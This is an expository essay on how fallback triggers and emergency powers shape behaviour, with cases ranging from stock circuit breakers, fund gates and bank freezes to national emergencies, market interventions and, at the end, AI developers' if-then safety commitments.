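*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed how a circuit breaker could make prices more volatile. Investors who need to trade, and who fear that a halt will shut them out, place their orders earlier, when fewer people are ready to take the other side, so their orders move prices more. If a smaller market trades the same shares, some investors move there, and prices become calmer in the main market but more volatile in the smaller one.

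*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) finds a similar effect in a market where nobody has inside information and everyone can trade freely until the halt. Its model has an optimist, who borrows to buy shares, and a pessimist, who lends to him. Before the halt, the optimist can sell some shares whenever the price falls. Once trading stops, he cannot sell, and a bad enough outcome would leave him unable to repay. He therefore has to sell the shares he bought with borrowed money before the halt, and the pessimist will buy them only at a price he considers fair.

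Suppose the optimist thinks a share is worth 100 and the pessimist thinks it is worth 80. If the optimist has 90% of the wealth, the price in an open market is about 98, but it must fall to 80 when the breaker closes the market. If they have equal wealth, the price falls only from 90 to 80. The drop is therefore largest when pessimists own little. The optimist also anticipates the drop and sells as the price approaches the threshold, so the breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile even before it halts trading.

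The breaker makes very large price swings within a day less likely, but it also makes the market more likely to reach the threshold. A regulator who studies price records from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will trip, and may set the threshold too tight.

China's stock market circuit breaker may have hastened the falls it was meant to contain. After a turbulent 2015, the regulator introduced a breaker in January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 4, the first day of trading under the new rule, the market hit both thresholds. After the first halt ended, it took only 7 minutes to reach the second threshold. On January 7 the market hit both again, and the whole trading day lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

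Something similar had happened in New York on October 27, 1997. A fall of 350 points, or 4.5%, set off a 30-minute halt. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the market had reached the second threshold of 550 points, or about 7.1%, and closed early. In percentage terms, both thresholds were almost the same as China's. In both countries, investors who came back from the first halt knew that another small fall would keep them from selling until the next day. But bad news could also have caused the second fall, and we can't separate the two explanations without seeing how those days would have gone without the breaker.

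US exchanges later moved the thresholds further apart. A fall of 7% or 13% now halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The first threshold tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread:

| Date | Time of the halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
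| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

The market never reached the second threshold. The exchanges' own review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), concludes that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, which the exchanges' trade association published, finds that traders held back from aggressive selling just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. According to *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

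These tests are weaker than they look. The first three halts came within six minutes of the market opening, and the third came after one second. Share-index futures had already fallen by their overnight limit of 5% on all three dates, so most of the selling pressure existed before anyone could react to the approaching halt. March 18 was the only date when the market drifted towards the threshold for a couple of hours.

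The published version of the model, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), includes a test that doesn't depend on these four days. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they used trading records for S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the market approached the threshold, prices became more volatile, further falls became more likely, and trading increased. Falling markets are usually volatile anyway, so the most informative result is that volatility rose faster close to the threshold.

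The disagreement is partly about which kind of halt people fear. In the model, the market stays closed until the end of the day, as it did in China after a 7% fall. A 15-minute pause locks an investor in for much less time, so she has less reason to sell before it starts. Price limits on single shares interfere even less, because trading can usually continue at any price within the limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that such limits slowed price movements as shares approached them, in the country where the market-wide breaker failed.

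Laboratory markets give similar evidence. In a study published in 2001, Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman ran nine markets, some with a temporary halt, some with a closure, and some with neither. The threat of a closure led participants to trade earlier, as Subrahmanyam predicted. But prices strayed no further from the asset's true value than in markets with no circuit breaker, so hurried trading doesn't always lead to a price collapse.

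### Money market funds and the 30% line

The clearest field evidence comes from money market funds. Investors use these funds much like bank accounts and can withdraw every day, while the funds lend the money out for short periods. Prime funds lend partly to companies and banks, and these loans can be hard to sell in a crisis. Investors rushed to withdraw money from prime funds in 2008 after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

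In 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, approved a suspension rule, effective in 2016. If a prime fund's weekly liquid assets (cash and whatever it could turn into cash within a week) fell below 30% of its total assets, the fund could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days or charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2%. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, expected the rule to reduce the risk of runs. Commissioner Kara Stein warned that investors would rush to withdraw their money before a suspension began. Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule.

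In the two weeks from March 9, 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from the prime funds that served institutions, about 30% of the total. Funds with fewer liquid assets lost more, but this could have happened without the rule, because people have good reason to leave a fund that is running out of cash. *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore looked for signs that investors were watching the 30% line itself. Outflows accelerated as funds approached it, and nothing similar had happened near 30% in the run of 2008, when the line had no legal meaning. The amount a fund could turn into cash within a day did not predict withdrawals. A worried investor should care about that amount at least as much, but the suspension rule did not use it.

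*Sophisticated and Unsophisticated Runs* (Cipriani and La Spada, 2020) compares dollar funds based in Europe that faced similar gates and fees with exempt funds that had the same kinds of investors. The exempt funds lost 1.3 percentage points less of their assets a day. American institutional funds whose share of liquid assets was 10 percentage points lower at the end of 2019 lost an extra 1.1 percentage points a day during the run. Cipriani and La Spada used the 2019 figures because the withdrawals partly determined how many liquid assets funds held in March.

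Withdrawals from individual investors' funds, by contrast, did not rise when the funds were close to the threshold, which suggests that a trigger affects only investors who watch it. But individuals did leave funds run by companies whose institutional clients were leaving, so a run that starts among informed investors can spread to people who don't know the rules.

The rule also made the funds' reserves harder to use. A fund that paid departing investors out of its liquid assets moved closer to the 30% threshold, which gave the remaining investors a reason to leave. Otherwise, it had to sell loans in a market where trading had almost stopped. The run stopped only when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began lending to banks so that they could buy assets from the funds.

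Only one fund fell below 30%, and it imposed neither a gate nor a fee. *Previous Reform Made Prime Funds Less Resilient This Time Around*, by the funds' trade association, the ICI, reports that investors became more likely to leave as a fund neared 35%. The ICI wanted the rule repealed, but its account fits the payroll example, in which a 2% chance of a freeze is enough reason to leave. In July 2023, the SEC removed the gates and the link between fees and the liquidity threshold (SEC 2023).

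### A freeze that prevents a run if people believe in it

In a 1983 model by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, a bank that promises to freeze deposits early enough never has to freeze them, but the gates did not achieve this in practice.

Suppose 100 people each deposit 1. Forty will need their money early and sixty can wait, but the bank can't tell them apart. It keeps 40 in cash and invests 60. Each unit invested grows to 1.5 if the bank leaves it alone, but brings in only 0.5 if the bank has to sell early. Anyone who withdraws early gets 1, and those who wait share the investment proceeds, which normally gives them 1.5 each.

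If all 100 people try to withdraw at once, the bank can raise only 40 + 30 = 70, and the last thirty get nothing, so anyone who expects a run does best to join it. If the bank instead promises to stop all payments after the fortieth withdrawal, it never has to sell an investment. Anyone who waits then gets at least 1.5 whatever the others do, so people who can wait have no reason to run.

The model differs from the money market funds in what the freeze does for those who stay. In the model, it protects their 1.5, and they don't need the money any sooner. Institutions used prime funds as cash, so ten days without access could hurt them badly, and they got no extra reward for staying.

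Another difficulty, raised by Ennis and Keister (2007) in *Bank Runs and Institutions*, is whether the authorities would carry out the promise. If a run did start, about 24 of the first 40 people in the queue could have waited, and 24 people with urgent needs would still be outside when the bank stopped paying. A complete freeze would leave those 24 with nothing, so a government that cared about them would relent.

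Suppose a court finds these 24 people and orders the bank to pay each of them 1. To raise 24, the bank has to sell 48 of its 60 investments, and the remaining 12 grow to only 18. The 36 patient people still waiting get 0.5 each. A patient depositor who foresees this should join the run, because she has a 40% chance of reaching the counter in time to get 1 and loses nothing by trying. The result is similar if the authorities freeze deposits too late, because once the bank has paid about 23 people beyond the fortieth, those who wait can expect less than 1.

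Ennis and Keister point out that this is the flood-plain problem again. They prove that the promise can still be credible if few people are likely to have urgent needs. It isn't credible if depositors dislike risk enough, because leaving someone with nothing then looks too cruel. Even a court that paid urgent cases less than 1, to save more for the others, could leave the bank open to a run.

Argentina's freeze of December 2001 had both weaknesses. Deposits had fallen by 21.8% since February, and by almost 3% on November 30 alone. The government announced a 90-day freeze but let people withdraw up to 1,000 pesos a month from each account, and later extended the freeze in various forms until early 2003. Depositors could also go to court and claim an urgent need. By June 2003 they had filed almost 192,000 cases, and the courts had awarded them 14 billion pesos. These figures show why a depositor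 might doubt that the government would keep deposits frozen, but they don't show that people ran because they expected leniency, since Argentina had many other problems.

### When expecting an exit forces it

A bank run uses up the bank's cash, but expectations can make a promise more painful to keep even if nobody withdraws anything. Maurice Obstfeld analysed this in the 1990s for governments that fix their exchange rate but keep the option of devaluing in an emergency.

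A version of the earlier central-bank example shows how this works. The government dislikes inflation and wants output 2% above normal. Inflation is zero if it keeps the peg, but if it abandons the peg, it can choose its preferred inflation rate and suffers a political penalty of 5. There is no slump or other shock.

| What people expect when they set wages | Government's loss if it keeps the peg | Loss if it abandons the peg | What it does |
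|---|---|---|---|
| The peg will hold | 4 | 7 | Keeps it |
| Prices will rise by 2% after a devaluation | 16 | 13 | Abandons it |

If people trust the peg, the government keeps it. If they expect a devaluation, they demand wages 2% higher. With the peg in place, employers can't raise prices to cover the higher wages, and output falls to 2% below normal. The government then prefers to devalue, and inflation is the 2% that people expected.

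Whether a self-fulfilling crisis can happen depends on how much the government would suffer by leaving. In the example, a government that would suffer less than 2 always leaves, and one that would suffer more than 8 always stays. Between 2 and 8, whether it leaves depends on what people expect. Such crises are hard to identify in practice. Speculators seldom attack a government whose economy is so strong that it would obviously stay, and a government in trouble may be in the middle range or may have been about to leave anyway.

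The all-or-nothing exit is part of the problem. In Lohmann's model, the government can overrule the central banker at a cost, and she gives way only as far as she must to avoid that. With the same cost of 5 and the same expectation of 2% inflation, she could hold inflation to about 0.4%. Because inflation would be lower than people expected, they would have reason to lower their expectation the next time they set wages.

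Trade escape clauses may have a mild form of the problem too. An exporter who expects a safeguard tariff can ship goods early to avoid it, and the resulting surge helps the importing country justify the tariff.

### Bonds that convert when the share price falls

Contingent convertible bonds turn into shares when a bank gets into trouble, which cancels part of its debt without a government rescue. Some economists wanted the bank's share price to trigger the conversion, because prices react faster than accounts. But the share price also depends on whether investors expect conversion. Suresh Sundaresan and Zhenyu Wang showed that there may therefore be more than one price consistent with the rule, or none.

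Suppose a bank has 10 shares and owes its convertible bondholders 20. The bonds convert into shares if the share price is 5 or lower. If they don't convert, the shareholders own what is left of the bank's value after subtracting the 20 and its other debts. If they do, the old and new shareholders own what is left after subtracting only the other debts, with an equal amount for each share.

| New shares for bondholders | Value after other debts | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Outcomes consistent with the rule |
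|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 6.00 | 4.00 | Both |
| 2 | 66 | 4.60 | 5.50 | Neither |
| 4 | 80 | 6.00 | 5.71 | No conversion |

With 10 new shares, conversion hurts the existing shareholders. If investors expect it, the price falls to 4 and the bonds convert; otherwise the price stays at 6 and they don't. A speculator might profit by frightening investors into moving the price from one to the other. With 2 new shares, conversion helps the existing shareholders, and no price is consistent with what investors expect. A price of 4.60 would require conversion, but investors who expected that would bid the price up to 5.50, which rules conversion out.

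The terms work if conversion at the trigger price transfers no value between shareholders and bondholders. For example, if the bank owes bondholders 20 and the trigger price is 5, four new shares are worth what they are owed. Such terms are hard to set years ahead because the market value of the bonds changes with interest rates and the bank's risk.

Douglas Davis, Oleg Korenok and Edward Prescott tested such triggers in laboratory markets. In one version, conversion was automatic once the price reached a fixed level. In another, a participant acting as regulator watched the price and decided whether to convert. Both versions produced distorted prices and mistaken conversions. Using a regulator did not remove the circularity, because traders tried to guess what the regulator would do, and their guesses affected the prices the regulator relied on. Banks have mostly issued bonds triggered by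 accounting ratios or a regulator's decision, including the Credit Suisse bonds written down in 2023.

### Weakening the pull

A designer could keep the threshold secret or draw it at random, so that people can't time their exit to it. This should help if people are racing to sell just before a known price. It helps less if they would lose far more by being caught than by leaving early, since they will leave as soon as they notice the danger. Making the threshold public but leaving the response vague seems a particularly poor compromise. The money market funds could decide for themselves whether to impose a gate below 30%, and investors left anyway.

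Changing what the trigger measures may be more useful. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility instead of the price level has a weaker magnet effect. Hui Chen, the paper's lead author, would look for direct evidence that trading has become disorderly. Vereckey reports that Chen saw no obvious signs of this before the halts of March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them. Chen also recommends wider thresholds in countries where prices normally move a lot, so that ordinary news doesn't bring the market close to a halt.

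Short halts with plenty of room between thresholds have the better record so far. After the first halt, a further fall of 2 percentage points would close the Chinese market for the day. In the American market in 2020, it took a further 6 points to trigger another 15-minute pause and 13 to close the market. On March 16, the American market fell 12% without reaching the second threshold. But people have to believe that the halt will be short, which is easier when an exchange reopens at a set time than when a government has just frozen the banks.

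A safety valve that slows people down without stopping them gives them less reason to leave before it is triggered. The SEC took this approach when it replaced the gates. Under the new rule, described in K&L Gates' *Out With the Old in With the New* (2023), an institutional prime fund must charge departing investors a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5% of its assets, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. An investor who expects heavy withdrawals tomorrow can still try to avoid the fee by leaving today, but if many others do the same, today's withdrawals will exceed 5% and they will all have to pay it.

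## Is judgement in the crisis better than a rule?

Someone who decides during the crisis can consider factors that no trigger measures, and without a fixed threshold, people can't rush to act just before it is reached. But the decision-maker may use the power when little is wrong, or keep it after the danger has passed. Governments have declared enough emergencies for researchers to look for patterns. Market operators override their own rules less often, but those cases leave detailed records of who decided, on what authority, and who paid.

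### What constitutions allow

About nine in ten constitutions contain rules for emergencies. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) scores these rules from 0 to 1 on six features and averages the scores into an index. Three features measure how easily a government can declare an emergency: who may declare it, who must approve it, and what kinds of event qualify. The other three measure the powers the government gains by declaring one, such as dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, or censoring the press and seizing property.

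Ghana's 1957 independence constitution scores 0.14. Its 1969 constitution, which let the head of government declare an emergency and allowed rights to be suspended, scores 0.51, and Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31.

The index gives every feature equal weight, so a constitution that lets a president declare an emergency at will but grants no extra powers can score the same as one that requires parliament's consent and then grants almost every power. For most purposes, it is therefore better to look separately at how easily an emergency can be declared and what powers it grants. The index also measures only what the constitution permits, and governments can rely on ordinary statutes or ignore the constitution.

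Some checks on emergency powers have become more common. The share of emergency constitutions that required someone other than the declarer to approve an emergency rose from 44% in 1950 to 56% in 2017. The share that set a time limit and gave the legislature a say in extensions rose from 19% in 1979 to 36% in 2017.

### Do governments use generous powers more?

The pandemic was an unusually good test because the same threat reached nearly every country within a few months. By May 10, 2020, 99 governments had declared an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt had earlier found that governments declared more emergencies where the constitution made it easy. In *This time is different?* (2021), they found that ease made no clear difference during the pandemic, but governments that stood to gain more power were significantly more likely to declare an emergency.

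They conclude that governments behaved as power-maximisers and that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant. Their own estimates don't support the second claim, since governments were also more likely to declare an emergency as infections rose. The first looks less tidy too once they divide countries by how far the executive can make law by decree in normal times:

| Powers gained by declaring | Democracies, weak decree powers | Democracies, strong decree powers | Autocracies, weak decree powers | Autocracies, strong decree powers |
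|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 79% | 41% | 18% | 45% |
| Many | 79% | 60% | 57% | 20% |

The percentages are the shares of governments that declared an emergency. Among democracies with weak decree powers, the size of the prize made no difference, and among autocracies with strong ones, the relationship was reversed. These are raw shares, and some of the groups may be small, but they suggest that democratic governments treat decrees as a substitute for declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees and India imposed a national lockdown, both without declaring a state of emergency. As with safeguards and anti-dumping duties, a researcher who counts only the formal exit will miss some governments that used another route.

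Evidence of abuse is also mixed. According to the paper's summary, many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to curtail press freedom, but governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely than others to act against journalists. Among autocracies, 52% of those with generous emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with modest powers. However, autocrats who give themselves generous powers may be more likely to arrest journalists anyway.

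Bjørnskov and Voigt had earlier found that natural disasters kill more people, relative to the number affected, in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency power. This pattern appeared whether or not the government had declared an emergency. If the powers themselves caused the extra deaths, it should appear mainly where governments had declared an emergency and could use them, so some other difference between the countries may explain part of the pattern.

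A more direct measure of abuse is whether an emergency was lawful. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, classifies 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and governments did so more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters. During the pandemic, however, Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Covid and the Constitution* (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also where the rule of law was better. This may be because strict rules are easier to break, or because independent courts and lawyers are more likely to expose a breach.

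The two studies agree that unlawful emergencies were more common where the constitution gave the government more latitude, either by listing more grounds for declaring an emergency or, during the pandemic, through more permissive emergency provisions. One might have expected the opposite, since a government with broad legal powers has less need to exceed them.

### Do emergencies weaken democracy?

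*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) followed sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This increase is relative, so a democracy with a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year would have a 3.5% chance in an emergency. The previous edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), covered the same number of democracies over the same period but put the increase at 59%, so the exact size depends on the analysis.

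The main difficulty is that a state of emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline as well as a cause of it. A leader who intends to dismantle democracy has good reason to declare an emergency, and a coup attempt or an economic collapse can lead to both an emergency and a decline. Lührmann and Rooney allowed for factors such as economic development and inequality, but they couldn't observe what leaders intended. In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they summarise the 2019 results by saying that emergencies "coincide" with democratic decline, which is a safer claim than saying that emergencies cause it.

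After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's President Erdoğan declared an emergency that allowed him to govern by decree. His government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. The emergency gave him the legal means, but the coup attempt gave him a motive and an excuse, and he might have found other means. The Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's democratic decline to 2010, well before its government declared a pandemic emergency. The institute also finds that a series of presidential orders in India amounted to undeclared rule by decree.

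Written safeguards don't clearly separate the countries that abuse emergency powers from those that don't. Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, contrasts Mexico with Egypt. By spring 2020, Mexico had declared only one emergency under its 1917 constitution, in 1942. Egypt has spent long periods under emergency rule despite its safeguards.

### The American emergencies that don't end

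A Senate committee found in 1973 that four national emergencies were still in force, including one Franklin Roosevelt declared during the banking crisis of 1933, as Little recounts for History.com. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. According to POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from a government watchdog, the law had three main safeguards. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it, Congress could end it at any time without the president's signature, and Congress would consider every six months whether to end it.

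The second safeguard disappeared in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress could not reverse presidential actions without giving the president a chance to veto the reversal, according to The Hill. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply. Since then, ending an emergency against the president's wishes has required two-thirds of both houses, so a president can keep one going with the support of 34 senators. The Act still has a fast-track procedure that lets a simple majority force a final vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2020). In 2019, the House voted 245 to 182 and the Senate 59 to 41 against Trump's border emergency, but these majorities were too small to override his veto (Manne and Weinberger, *Trust the Process*, 2020).

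The automatic expiry has done little, because the president who benefits from an emergency can renew it by publishing a notice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by a legal institute at New York University, shows that presidents renewed more than 40 emergencies in the year to June 2026. The oldest, over Iran, dates from 1979, and about a dozen are more than twenty years old. One emergency accidentally lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president had issued the previous renewal too early. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but the president who signed the measure already planned to end the emergency a month later.

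These numbers make the problem look worse than it is in one respect. Most of the emergencies support sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president freeze foreign assets and restrict foreign transactions only after declaring an emergency. Ending an emergency would end the sanctions that depend on it, so presidents of both parties keep renewing these emergencies. They are using an emergency law for routine foreign policy because Congress made the sanctions power depend on a declared emergency.

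Presidents long showed restraint in declaring emergencies for purposes other than sanctions. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five such declarations before 2019, all in response to sudden events such as the attacks of September 11 and Hurricane Katrina. President Trump broke with this practice in 2019, when he declared a border emergency to obtain money for a wall that Congress had declined to fund in full. The law had allowed this for decades, so something else must have restrained earlier presidents, perhaps custom or fear of the political consequences.

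*Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a bill from that year under which an emergency would have expired after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. To continue the emergency, a president would have needed a majority in both houses instead of a third of one. Congress did not pass the bill.

### Tariffs by emergency

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use the sanctions law to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over drugs arriving from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over annual trade deficits that the order's title described as "large and persistent", although a persistent deficit is close to the opposite of a sudden event.

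Importers and several states sued. The tariffs stayed in force while the cases went through the courts, and importers paid well over $100 billion. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the law does not authorise tariffs. Trump ended the emergency tariffs the same day.

The Court ruled on which powers an emergency gives the president, not on whether a trade deficit can be an emergency. Judges can answer the first question by reading the statute, without second-guessing the president about the state of the world. The ruling left the emergency declaration in place, and the Brennan Center's list shows that Trump renewed it a month later. The Court also did not say how importers should get their money back.

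Trump immediately turned to another law, which allows a general import surcharge of up to 15% for no more than 150 days unless Congress extends it. The sanctions law neither capped the rate nor required Congress's consent to continue the tariffs. Judicial review therefore moved the president from an open-ended power to a limited one, but only after he had used the open-ended one for about a year.

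### Cancelling a morning's trade in nickel

In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange had no daily price limit for nickel and relied on margin instead. Anyone who has promised to deliver metal later loses money when the price rises, and the exchange's clearing house, which guarantees the trades, collects cash (margin) from its members to cover the loss. This works as long as members can pay, and the exchange can judge that only if it knows how large their customers' positions are.

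The London Metal Exchange did not know the size of the bet that Tsingshan, a Chinese metals company, had made on nickel falling. The bet was enormous, and most of it was in private contracts with banks that the exchange couldn't see. Russia, a major nickel producer, then invaded Ukraine. Nickel closed at $48,078 a tonne on March 7 and passed $100,000 early the next morning. The clearing house would have had to demand nearly $20 billion in margin, and the exchange expected several members to default.

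The exchange's chief executive halted trading at 8:15 a.m. and, around noon, cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. The rulebook let the exchange cancel trades whenever it considered this appropriate. The market stayed closed for eight days.

The cancellation spared those who had bet on a fall and took profits from those who had sold at the peak. Two of those sellers, the hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street, claimed about $470 million between them. The High Court in London rejected their claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024. The judges asked whether the exchange had the power to cancel and had used it rationally. The exchange could win without showing that it had made the best choice, because the power was so broadly worded.

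Britain's financial regulator was more critical of the exchange's earlier conduct. In 2025 it fined the exchange £9.2 million because the junior staff on duty overnight had not been properly trained to recognise a disorderly market and had loosened the automatic checks on prices. The exchange has since limited daily price moves to 15%, which would have stopped nickel at about $55,300 on March 8. Tsingshan would still have been in trouble, but the exchange would have had hours or days to find out how serious the trouble was before anyone traded at $100,000.

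### Suspending a market to keep the lights on

Australia's eastern electricity market had a written fallback, which caused the emergency. When wholesale prices over seven days added up to more than a set amount, the Australian Energy Market Operator capped them at A$300 per megawatt-hour. Officials chose that figure in 2008, assuming it would cover the cost of running almost any power station.

By June 2022, war had raised the price of coal and gas, several coal plants were out of service, and the weather was cold. Prices crossed the threshold in one state after another, and the cap took effect. A station that spent A$400 on fuel for each megawatt-hour lost A$100 on each one it sold. Generators withdrew their offers, and the operator had to order them to run, one by one. They could claim compensation for costs above the cap, but the procedure was slow and the result uncertain, so a generator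 was surer of what it would be paid if it waited for an order.

On June 15, the operator concluded that it could no longer run the market under the normal rules and suspended it in all five regions for the first time. The electricity rules allowed it to do this in such a situation. The lights stayed on while the operator decided centrally which stations would run, paid them according to a fixed schedule, and compensated those whose costs were higher. Electricity buyers bore the expense.

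The operator first let normal pricing resume while keeping the suspension formally in place, watched the market for more than a day, and then lifted the suspension on June 24. In its review, the operator blamed the combination of fuel costs, plant failures and the low cap. Australia's rule-maker doubled the cap to A$600 later that year.

Judgement did better than the rule here, but much of its success depended on other rules, which set out when the operator could step in and what it owed the generators. The underlying mistake was an ordinary failure to update the cap, which had not changed for fourteen years. A cap linked to fuel prices would probably have kept more of the generators in the market.

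### Writing off the Credit Suisse bonds

Swiss rules for large banks assumed that a bank with enough capital was safe. Credit Suisse's convertible bonds would lose their value if its main capital ratio fell below 7%, or if the bank needed a certain kind of public rescue. At the end of 2022 the ratio was about 14%. Depositors lost confidence and left anyway, and by mid-March 2023 the bank was close to running out of cash, even though the capital trigger had not been met.

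On March 19, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse, with large central-bank loans. It also issued an emergency ordinance that allowed the financial regulator, FINMA, to order the bonds written off. FINMA did so the same day. Holders lost about 16.5 billion Swiss francs, while shareholders, who normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, received UBS shares worth 3 billion.

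A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2024 that the authorities had helped to avert a global financial crisis, but it criticised their earlier supervision of the bank. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court considered only the write-off and annulled FINMA's order for it. The court found that the bonds' conditions for a write-off had not been met, because the bank still had enough capital and the public support consisted of loans that did not add to it. It also held that the ordinance was not an adequate basis for taking so much property. The court left open what bondholders would get back, and FINMA and UBS appealed.

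These verdicts are compatible, since the takeover may have been necessary even if the write-off was unlawful. But bondholders waited two and a half years for the ruling, and by then UBS had absorbed the bank, which makes the write-off hard to undo. The London exchange won its case and the Swiss regulator lost, and the main difference was the text each relied on. The exchange's members had accepted a rule that allowed cancellation at its discretion, whereas the bondholders had bought a contract with specific triggers, and the government tried to add another on the last day.

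### What the two kinds of evidence can show

The cross-country studies include governments that had emergency powers and didn't use them, whereas the three market cases are all interventions, because nobody writes a case history of an exchange that considered cancelling trades and decided against it. Famous interventions alone can't show whether operators step in too often or too rarely. Large samples can also reveal a tendency that no single case would, such as the link between longer lists of permitted grounds for declaring an emergency and unlawful emergencies.

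On the other hand, a dataset records that a government declared an emergency and that things then got worse, but seldom what the government knew, what else it could have done, or whether the decline had already begun. The cases show these things, sometimes hour by hour. We know that Australian generators withdrew because of the cap, since the operator saw their offers disappear after it took effect. Nobody has comparable evidence that an emergency declaration caused a democracy to decline.

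Governments and markets also differ in what the decision-maker wants. A president may gain from an emergency for years, whereas the Australian operator gained nothing by keeping its market shut and the London exchange was losing business. That makes market lessons about how to end an emergency risky to apply to governments.

### Which checks seem to matter

The best-supported check is to have emergency powers lapse automatically unless someone other than their holder votes to extend them, though the evidence comes mostly from cases without this check. The National Emergencies Act has a one-year limit but lets the president renew an emergency, and dozens have lasted longer than a year. This is strong evidence that a time limit does little if the person who benefits can extend it. There is less evidence that a stricter version works. Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend time limits, the expiry of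 laws passed during an emergency, and court review, but their index measures none of these, so their results don't test the advice.

Separating the person who declares an emergency from the person who gains by it makes sense in theory, but the evidence for it is moderate at best. Before the pandemic, governments declared fewer emergencies where declaring was harder. However, the index of difficulty combines the need for approval with who declares and on what grounds, so it doesn't isolate the effect of separation. The index had no predictive power in 2020, perhaps because legislatures were frightened too. Two market cases add only weak evidence. Of the decision-makers in the market cases, the Australian operator had the least at stake and attracted the least controversy, while the London exchange's clearing house could have lost money if members had defaulted.

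Later review by a court works in the sense that it ended the emergency tariffs and annulled the Credit Suisse write-off. But it took about a year for the tariffs and two and a half for the write-off, and by then the money had long since changed hands. Review may be more valuable for making the next official more careful, but none of this evidence measures that effect. Bjørnskov and Voigt know of no dataset that tracks changes in how far constitutions let courts monitor emergency measures. Review also depends on the text judges must apply, as the nickel ruling shows, so a designer who writes "where the exchange considers it appropriate" has largely given up review in advance.

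The evidence for a duty to compensate is the thinnest. Australia's generators were entitled to compensation but still withdrew, because they couldn't be sure how much they would receive. The operator didn't pay the compensation itself, so the duty protected generators but gave the operator no reason to hesitate. If the decision-maker had to pay, the duty would work more like the penalties in Lohmann's model of central banking. If the London exchange had owed Elliott and Jane Street their $470 million, it might well have cancelled the trades anyway, because it feared defaults on margin calls of nearly $20 billion, but it would have had a stronger reason to put trained staff on the night shift.

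## Fallbacks in AI developers' own safety policies

The safety policies of the companies that build the most advanced AI systems assume that a company can measure what a new model is able to do and can have strong enough safeguards ready in time. They usually include fallbacks in case either assumption fails. The developer runs the tests and judges the results itself. Unlike a president, who gains power by declaring an emergency, a developer loses revenue by declaring its own model dangerous, so it is more likely to miss a crisis than to raise a false alarm.

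AI developers have taken all four positions on fallbacks. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic was in effect arguing that its mechanism needed no fallback. Most published policies rely on triggers written in advance. Until February 2026, Anthropic also promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, which was close to a commitment without an exit. When both companies stopped some of their training later that year, they relied heavily on their own judgement.

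### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, if a company's model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay release or development until those safeguards are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company might have to prevent users from getting this help and prevent anyone from stealing the model. Someone who thinks such models are decades away loses little by agreeing, just as people who expected abatement to be cheap lost little by accepting a price ceiling on permits.

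Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, did much to popularise the idea. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) compares these commitments to the first version of a software product. They are often vague and thinly justified, but rigorous research on AI risks could take decades, so he wants companies to try something, notice the problems and revise. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions.

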